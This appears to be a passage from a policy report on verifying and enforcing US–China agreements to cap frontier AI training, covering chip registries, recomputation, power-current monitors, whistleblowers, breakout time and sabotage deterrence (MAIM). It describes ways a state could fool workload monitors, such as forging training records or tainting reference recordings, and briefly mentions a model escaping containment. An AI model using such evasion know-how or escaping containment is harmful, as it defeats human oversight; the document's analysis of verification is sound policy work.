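Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre, unlike an office, uses nearly the same power day and night, but so do refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The records also come from utilities in the inspected country, which could falsify them.

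Inspectors therefore have to visit suspicious buildings, which is practical only if there are few. Ten teams that each inspected one site a day could visit 1,325 data centres in about four and a half months, but would need more than eight years for 30,000. An agreement could also allow challenge inspections, in which one state demands a visit to a particular site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes this right, but no member used it in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a government would embarrass itself if it demanded a visit and found nothing.

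All of this becomes harder if a state tries to hide the site, which it could do by disguising the building, putting it underground, or spreading the chips over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 32,000-chip run.

Using several methods together makes detection more likely. Suppose satellites would find a secret site 50% of the time, chip records 60% and an informant 30%. If the methods fail independently, the site escapes all of them 14% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14. A government that is good at keeping secrets may defeat several methods at once, so the true chance of escape could be higher. Still, few governments would spend a billion dollars on chips if they thought the chance of losing them was anywhere near 86%. For a site with 320 chips, every method is weak and the state risks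 only $10 million.

### Checking what declared data centres do

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they still have to find out what it does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed system for this. Developers would confidentially declare their models, data, code and use of chips. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declaration is true, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. A violator will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so precision in one cannot make up for weakness in another.

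Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to test whether a declaration is true in 2023. It works as follows:

1. During training, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. This is a short code calculated from the weights. Any change to the weights changes the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the weights.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals.
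3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from randomly chosen chips and times.
4. The developer shows where in the declared run each fingerprint belongs.
5. A computer that both sides trust repeats a short stretch of the training and checks that the result matches.

The inspectors need to repeat very little of the run. If they divide it into 100,000 stretches and recompute 100, they do 0.1% of the original work. If the developer faked 5% of the stretches, they have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. If it faked only 0.1%, the chance is just under 10%.

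The match can only be approximate, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time and get slightly different results. A dishonest developer could try to exploit this tolerance by forging records of training that never happened. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the unsolved problems.

Recomputation also cannot reveal a secret run that used the same chips at another time. To detect one, inspectors need to account for the data centre's total computation. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s, which can do about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If inspectors can measure the total to within 10%, up to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP could go undeclared. That is too little to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP in one quarter, but it is 31 times the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft. To rule out a hidden run of that size, inspectors would have to measure the total to within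 about 0.3%.

If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the MIRI draft allows them to have the chips switched off. Checking that chips are off is far easier than checking what they compute, but the owner loses the use of them.

### Devices on and beside the chips

Chips could produce the evidence themselves. Many already have "secure boot", which is meant to let them run only approved system software. This software could make the chip sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data without revealing the data to the other party. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software non-profit, to run confidential safety tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers Nvidia's version the most relevant today because it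 is built into the AI chip, but says that using it to prove what a chip has done still requires research and development.

An inspector would have to trust a chip that a rival owns and may have designed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had been certified to a high standard. Researchers found 55 weaknesses in related Intel and AMD technology in 2024 alone. Baker and colleagues expect current AI chips to have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture, and calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

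A separate device beside the chip avoids some of these problems, because it can be simple, both sides can examine it, and operators can add it to existing hardware. One type, a network tap, copies a sample of the data that passes between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for such a device, so far only as a schematic. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects AI chips. A tap is also of little use if the traffic is encrypted and the operator withholds the key.

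Another type of device measures physical signals such as electric current. Training a model loads a chip differently from running one, so the current can show which is happening. In two tests in 2026, researchers gave a classifier labelled examples of different kinds of work, and it identified training with 97 and 98% accuracy. But when they disguised the training in ways that the examples did not cover, detection fell as low as 43% in one test and 48% in the other. In one of the tests, an additional check raised detection back to at least 98%.

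Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach, which needs no examples of cheating. He recorded what one Nvidia H200 did during permitted work (running a small language model, or sitting idle) and flagged everything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

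These results come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The disguises were also fixed in advance, whereas a state would study the detector and adapt. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips or investigate only a sample. An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone was training a model. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost constantly when the chip did undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI.

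His most worrying finding is that if the operator mixes some training into the recording of permitted work, the monitor can later miss hidden training. It would also raise no alarm on permitted work, so inspectors would see nothing wrong. They would have to supervise the recording and regularly run some training of their own to check that the monitor reacts. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they compare a warhead with a reference warhead, because they first have to know that the reference is real.

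### People who could reveal a violation

A secret project can evade sensors and still be exposed by someone involved in it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95%, compared with 18% for a team of 20.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that an employer cannot easily silence them. Employees could confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, report anonymously and receive a reward if they are right. Inspectors would also interview staff and look for contradictions. None of this needs new technology, so states could start soon.

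The agreement would have to protect whistleblowers by law. Otherwise, an engineer in Hangzhou who told American inspectors about a secret training run, or one in California who told Chinese inspectors, could face trial for espionage. Even then, an engineer might doubt that the government would keep its promise.

History also suggests that a state can hide a large programme for years. From the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of workers. Western governments learned its true scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. People in such programmes do not decide independently whether to leak, because they share the same fears and loyalties and the same security service watches them all. AI may make secrecy easier by replacing many of the engineers.

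National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's cooperation, by intercepting communications, breaking into networks or recruiting informants. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from these agencies. Other countries then have to decide whether to believe an intelligence agency that cannot show all its evidence.

### How ready the methods are

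Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors. One of the broadest proposals is a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, which combines inspectors with cameras, devices on and beside chips, checks at chip factories, satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers. States could use some of these methods much sooner than others.

| Method | Readiness | Who must trust whom | What it misses |
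|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Practical for new chips | Inspectors must trust factory records and chip identities | Older chips that nobody can trace |
| Satellites and electricity records | Within a year | Satellites need no trust; electricity records require trust in utilities | Small or disguised sites |
| On-site inspections | Long used in arms control | The host must trust inspectors not to spy | Sites that nobody suspects |
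| Recomputing part of a run | Methods exist; forgery is unsolved | Both sides must trust the computer that repeats the work | Other work on the same chips |
| Features built into chips | Needs years of development | Inspectors must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer | Older chips and unknown flaws |
| Network taps | Design stage | Both sides must trust the device | Encrypted traffic, unless the operator shares the key |
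| Current and power sensors | Tested on single chips | The operator must trust the device, and inspectors the reference recording | Small amounts of computation |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start soon | Staff must trust promises of protection | Small, loyal teams |
| National intelligence | In use now | Other countries must trust the agency | Well-kept secrets |

The methods ready for use are mostly good at finding buildings and people, while those that show what happens inside a chip still need development. Sensors, taps and recomputation work only at sites that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten write that existing proposals concentrate on monitoring known sites, but that the search for hidden sites will fail first as the training runs that matter get smaller.

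### Inspection without exposing secrets

A state may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply, because what inspectors learn could help a rival plan an attack or improve its own weapons. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. If checking for cheating requires more transparency than a state can safely allow, the two sides cannot agree, even though both would benefit from having fewer weapons.

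One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors needed wide access to look for forbidden weapons, but the same access could reveal how to attack the government. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. Saddam Hussein had a reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not he was hiding weapons, so his obstruction was poor evidence of cheating.

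Some of the facts that inspectors need about AI programs would do much more harm than others if a rival learned them. The number and location of chips show how much computing power a country has and where an enemy could strike. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so states can tolerate this kind of disclosure. Model weights and training methods are much more sensitive, because a rival that obtained them could use them at once.

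The proposed methods are meant to let inspectors check compliance without seeing the underlying information. The fingerprints in Shavit's scheme tie a developer to its records without revealing the weights, and a sensor that measures electrical current cannot copy a model. When a test does need the weights, Baker and colleagues suggest running it in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspecting state supplies the computers and makes sure nobody tampers with them, while the inspected state controls the building and everything that leaves it. The cluster runs the agreed test on the developer's data and outputs only a short result.

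A limit on outgoing information protects weights very well. A 2-terabyte model contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so copying it at 1,000 bits a day would take about 44 million years. Ideas are harder to protect, because 1,000 bits is enough for about 125 characters of text, which could be a useful hint about a new training method. The inspected state would therefore have to check the contents of each message as well as its length.

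Fixed tests that return only "pass" or "fail" leak the least information, but a human inspector who sees something odd will want to ask more questions, and each answer reveals a little more. Harack and colleagues discuss physically isolating auditors who volunteer for the work. An AI auditor is another possibility, since its operators could erase its memory afterwards, but nobody yet knows whether one would be reliable enough.

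The devices could also be used for spying or sabotage, so each side needs a way to check them. Baker and colleagues recommend the simplest possible design, open to both sides and identical in both countries. The operator would scan every device and take some apart, while the inspectors would seal the devices and check random samples for tampering. But publishing exactly how a detector works makes it easier to fool.

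These ideas reduce Coe and Vaynman's problem but do not remove it. The problem is mildest when inspectors only count chips or measure electricity, and worst in military data centres, where a government may not want to reveal even what kind of work it does. A government that refuses visits by foreign inspectors there might still accept sealed sensors or a verified shutdown.

### Which obligations are easiest to check

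How hard an obligation is to verify depends on how hard a violation is to detect, how much a state gains by cheating, and how much harm one missed violation does.

Advance notice is the easiest commitment to check. For runs above 10^26 FLOP, satellites and intelligence agencies give each side a fair chance of detecting a large data centre that the notices do not explain. A state that hides a run gains only some secrecy, and its rival is no worse off than it is today. Governments could therefore start exchanging notices before anyone installs sensors, and use the notices to practise the more difficult checks.

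To check containment, inspectors can visit a laboratory, confirm that a test network has no route to the internet and read the access records. But a lapse can last a few minutes and involve only a few chips, so measurements of total computation will not reveal it. Containment may be technically harder to check than a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but inspectors need less certainty about it because a state rarely gains from letting its own model escape. They mainly have to catch carelessness, and a careless laboratory is less likely than a dishonest one to have prepared for their visit. In the future, features built into chips might also prevent a model from running on unapproved hardware.

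A cap on training is harder to verify because a state that secretly exceeds it might gain a large lead. Inspectors would have to find hidden data centres and account for the declared ones before the run ends. At 10^26 FLOP this looks achievable, and Sacks is too pessimistic. A violator would have to hide thousands of chips for a year or tens of thousands for three months, along with their power supply and staff, and a single leak could expose the project. But he is right about the present, because the chip registry does not exist and nobody has shown that the sensors work on a frontier cluster. A government that stopped training this year would have to rely mostly on its spies to check whether other states were complying.

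At 10^24 FLOP, his claim is nearly true for any state determined to cheat. About 320 chips fit in an ordinary building, and the same amount of computation falls within the measurement error of a large data centre. A registry that tracked every chip might eventually reveal such a run, but it would have to start before many more chips were sold. The ceiling with the largest safety margin is therefore the hardest to verify, and a higher ceiling would have to fall towards this range over time.

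A ban on research is the hardest to verify, because ideas use no electricity that inspectors could detect. The interviews that Scher and colleagues propose would need few staff. If 10,000 people had the relevant skills and each spoke to an inspector for two hours a year, ten full-time interviewers could meet them all. But an interviewer cannot tell whether someone has left out an idea that exists only in a private notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to verify such a ban and acknowledges that the work could also help people evade one. Inspectors might discover an organised programme with hundreds of staff, but they have little chance of detecting work by a few trusted scientists.

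## Responding to a violation

Inspections deter a state from cheating only if it expects consequences when it is caught. In his 1961 essay "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that a government planning to cheat worries less about being discovered than about how the other side will respond.

No court or police force has authority over the United States and China, so states would have to enforce an agreement on each other. They can try denial, which means making the forbidden project fail, or punishment, which means doing the violator more harm than the project is worth to it.

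### What states can do to a great power

| Response | Who could use it against the US or China | Main cost to the user | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume its own training | Mainly the other of the two | Revives the race | None |
| Withdraw benefits | Whoever provides them | Loses what it received in return | None |
| Sanctions | The US, China or the EU | Lost trade and counter-sanctions | Little for months |
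| Deny chips | The US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, mainly against China | Lost sales, and a stronger push for Chinese chips | None on installed chips |
| Sabotage | A few states with skilled cyber forces | Retaliation, and loss of secret access | Delay |
| Force | The US, China and Russia | Possibly nuclear war | Could end it at the sites hit |

A party can respond to a violation by resuming its own training without anyone's permission. This removes much of the violator's advantage if the responding party has kept its chips and engineers, but it also brings back the danger that led to the agreement. A threat to respond in kind is more believable under a notice agreement, because a government that stops receiving notices loses almost nothing by no longer sending them.

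A penalty does little to deter violations if it is already in force. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten unless it first relaxes some restrictions in return for compliance. A threat to deny chips to the United States is barely credible, because Taiwan, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, depends on American protection.

Sanctions hurt the target country but are slow to change its behavior. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, but Russia kept fighting in Ukraine. China's economy is about eight times as large as Russia's, so sanctions on China would do correspondingly more harm to its trading partners.

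In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects material penalties to put only weak pressure on the great powers to comply, unless they can switch off each other's chips. He thinks they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation matters most while states still gain from trading with each other, which advanced AI might change.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) judges that a preventive war with a peer or near-peer would probably be extremely costly for the United States.

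### Why the Security Council cannot help

The UN Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions and can authorise force, but the United States and China could each veto such a resolution. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend such measures. The Council is therefore useful against smaller countries that no permanent member wants to protect.

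The MIRI draft has a similar gap. Its Executive Council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours.

Scher and colleagues do not require consensus for "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take them as a last resort, and the council would review them afterwards. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate action or treat it as aggression. It seems very unlikely that the United States or China would keep that promise after the other had hit one of its data centres with missiles.

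### What happened to past violators

The Soviet Union faced no public punishment after Vladimir Pasechnik exposed its secret biological weapons programme in 1989. Under the 1972 convention on biological weapons, states were to take complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The American and British governments instead raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, partly because they did not want to weaken him or endanger other arms talks. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but Russia never let foreign experts into its main military biological laboratories. A government that found a secret training run might likewise keep quiet to protect a trade deal.

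The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, after inspectors asked to see suspicious sites, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all and claimed that only one day of notice remained. Many governments have never accepted the withdrawal as valid, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes, but the dispute didn't stop the weapons programme. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

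The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a violation slower to carry out. Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that this increased the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

The Iran deal also prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If any participant complained, UN sanctions would return within 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, though Russia and China rejected the result. There are no UN sanctions on China to restore, but states could apply the same principle to other measures. For example, American chip restrictions could return automatically unless the US government certified every few months that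 China was complying.

The extra time gained through the Iran nuclear deal depended on continued political support for it. Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began breaking the limits a year later, and by 2023 a Pentagon official estimated that it needed about 12 days to produce enough fissile material for a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but in the following months inspectors could not confirm where its most highly enriched uranium was.

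### Breakout time for a training run

The corresponding measure for AI is breakout time, meaning how long a state needs, once it stops complying, to reach the capability the agreement was supposed to prevent. The training run is the part that is easiest to calculate:

days = total FLOP ÷ (chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × 86,400)

At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 floating-point operations a second. A run of 10^27 FLOP therefore takes about 290 days on 100,000 chips, or about 29 days on a million.

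A million chips would draw about 1,400 megawatts, so a state could hardly hide them. But it could expel the inspectors and openly use chips it had already declared. The table compares this with a secret run, using illustrative times for the other states' response.

| Days needed | Open breakout, a million declared chips | Secret run, 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detect it | 1 | 90 |
| Establish what it is and who is responsible | 1 | 30 |
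| Deliberate | 14 | 30 |
| Respond until the run stops | 30 | 60 |
| **Total** | **46** | **210** |
| **Run finishes after** | **29** | **290** |

The open breakout succeeds even though everyone knows about it the next day, while the secret run goes unnoticed for three months and still fails. Better detection therefore cannot solve the whole problem, and an agreement also has to limit what a state can do with the chips it has declared.

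Diplomatic procedure can take up much of the available time. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council then took two days to approve an inspection and the state took the full 24 hours allowed to open the site, a million chips could complete more than a quarter of the run before inspectors entered. The Iran deal allowed disputes over access to undeclared sites to last up to 24 days. Governments can also deliberate for far longer. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2014 and withdrew from it five years later.

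If the other state resumed its own training on the sixteenth day, with equally good chips and methods, it would finish 16 days after the violator. Whether such a lead matters depends on how quickly the finished model could help build a better one.

The calculation leaves out the time the violator would still need for reinforcement learning and for putting the model to use, which gives others longer to respond. It also doesn't account for the time the violator could save by continuing from an existing model, or for better training methods, which shorten every breakout. If efficiency triples every year, after two years 100,000 chips could match the 290-day run in about 32 days.

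### Terms that lengthen breakout

The most direct remedy is to limit how many chips a state has. With a tenth of the chips, a training run takes ten times as long. The limit also has to cover growth during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why with a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind it. When the pause begins, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If both keep adding chips for two years, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader must therefore spend more and more on monitoring to be sure of reacting in time, and eventually monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

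In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months. If the follower starts with as many chips as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months. These times depend on assumed costs and growth rates, so they are not forecasts, but they show why a pause that does not limit chip production gets weaker each month.

States could also agree to use chips that other governments can shut down. Scher and colleagues suggest "mutual killswitches", with which each side could permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips that need regular approval from several governments. If a million chips needed a new licence every week, they could do at most 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP after a refusal, about a quarter of the planned run. But a government would also be giving a rival, or a hacker, the means to shut down AI systems that its hospitals and banks might rely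 on.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that locks that stop chips from doing forbidden work can slow an honest state's response to a violation. If one state has secretly learned to defeat its locks, the honest state needs time to unlock its own chips before it can respond in kind, and the violator's lead grows in the meantime. If the devices only report what chips do, the honest state can start at once. Locks may still be better where even a short violation could cause a catastrophe.

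A third method is for the parties to place large clusters of chips in other countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. This works only if the host country is willing and able to resist a great power, and few are.

Proposals differ on how much notice a departing state should give. Finke recommends four months, so that if an outsider acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre, the parties can be free of the agreement by the time it is finished. Data centres have been built in as little as four months. The MIRI draft requires 12 months and makes the departing state remove its large clusters or disable them permanently. A long notice period protects against a party that leaves to race, but it makes it harder for the parties to respond to an outsider. North Korea shows that a state in a hurry may ignore the notice period, so physical limits that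 apply before anyone leaves are safer.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that does not need a treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has four premises:

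1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate the others.
2. Rivals understand this and would not trust a promise to use it peacefully.
3. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. It would take long enough for rivals to notice and react.
4. Frontier projects are easy to sabotage, since they depend on large data centres, fragile supply chains and poorly secured laboratories.

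If this is true, each state can expect its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, so it has little reason to try. Attacks would escalate from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

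Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that fully automated research is far too late a trigger, because little time may remain before superintelligence. A state could also approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and call for sabotage, or miss a new training method that needs few chips.

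Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact triggers. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them. This is a fair point about threats in general, but everyone would notice a cyberattack that caused a blackout. If AI does 60% of a laboratory's research one month and 65% the next, a rival may never have a clear moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite forecasts that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If it took weeks, as some critics fear, the threat would come too late.

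Another objection is that sabotage may only delay a project, since developers can restart a run from the last good saved copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Losing 11% of 100,000 chips would lengthen a 290-day run by about 36 days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence is useful even if it fails to stop a project, because the rival has to spend money on protection and, if it continues after several warnings, shows everyone how determined it is.

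An attack could also start a war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat "unilateral and coercive" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja) and worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, because states already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks. But a declared policy of sabotage could lead officials to treat it as a normal tool and use it sooner.

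Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily. This makes them easier to attack for now, but dispersing development would give an attacker more sites to find and hit. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

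Under MAIM, states should therefore not harden their projects too much, which conflicts with the need to protect weights from theft. It also conflicts with some American security advice, such as the recommendation in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that Washington commit to sanctions and other penalties for attacks on American AI infrastructure. Under MAIM, some Chinese ability to make such attacks would help keep the peace.

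### Whether sabotage can replace an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a basic form of MAIM needs no treaty but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They see deterrence as a way to bring reluctant states to an agreement and then make them keep it.

MIRI finds the original proposal circular. States would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. An agreement can solve this problem if both sides accept inspections before either suspects a violation. Under an agreement, a state also knows how to avoid an attack, and its rival has an option between ignoring a suspicion and bombing a building. MIRI would also move the trigger for a response to an earlier and more visible stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres.

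Sabotage is therefore more plausible as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a replacement for one. Even then, if an agreement depended on sabotage, a false alarm could undo it at any time.

Some RAND researchers propose ways to reduce the need for such threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, borrowing from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack early and more time to check its suspicions.

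### Hard cases

Suppose inspectors discover that an American company has trained a model far above the cap, and the US government credibly says that it didn't know. Punishing the United States at once would discourage it from reporting violations it discovers, but excusing it would reward it for not monitoring its companies.

A Cold War case suggests how to respond when a company commits the violation. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers, in breach of export rules that Western governments had agreed on. After the sale became public in 1987, Japan prosecuted the company and tightened its law, and the US Congress banned the subsidiary's products for three years. An AI agreement could similarly give the company's government a few days to stop the training run, hand over the records and begin a prosecution.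 The government would become responsible for the violation if it failed to do so, or if it had neglected its own inspections. The model's weights would also have to be destroyed or sealed under joint supervision, because otherwise the country would keep the benefit of the violation.

Evidence of a violation may also be too sensitive to publish. If American intelligence learns of a hidden Chinese data centre from an informant, publishing the proof could get the informant killed. Without proof, other countries may doubt the claim, since the United States told the Security Council in 2003 that Iraq had weapons that inspectors never found. The accuser can instead give inspectors a location and let them collect evidence that everyone can see. Foreign intelligence led the IAEA to the suspicious North Korean sites. Under the MIRI draft, officials could watch a suspected site and search departing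 vehicles during the 24 hours before inspectors enter, which would make it hard to remove thousands of chips.

Small violations are easy to excuse one at a time. Iran exceeded the nuclear deal's limits in steps, each too minor to start a war. A developer could similarly exceed a training cap by small amounts and blame measurement error. Suppose the parties tolerate an error of 5%, and 12 runs in a row exceed the cap by 4%. If the errors were random and equally likely in either direction, the chance of 12 straight overshoots would be 1 in 4,096. The agreement should therefore judge the pattern as well as each run. Penalties could start with extra monitoring and rise to the surrender of some chips, both of which the MIRI draft allows. Consistently applying modest penalties is likely to deter small violations better than threatening a severe penalty that nobody expects the parties to use.

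A company may also break the rules using chips in a third country. If a Chinese company carries out a forbidden training run at a rented data centre in Malaysia, China can order it to stop and Malaysia can cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the most reliable last resort at a monitored site, because the operator can switch off every chip from one place. The agreement should require both countries to act, so that neither can wait for the other, and the parties could compensate Malaysia for lost income.

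If Malaysia has not joined the agreement, the parties can stop selling it chips, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, or impose sanctions. These measures would hurt Malaysia far more than they would China, but would not stop a run already under way. The MIRI draft would also permit force against countries outside the agreement, citing the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. But the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments would not regard a training run as an armed attack, though they would probably regard a strike on the data centre as one.
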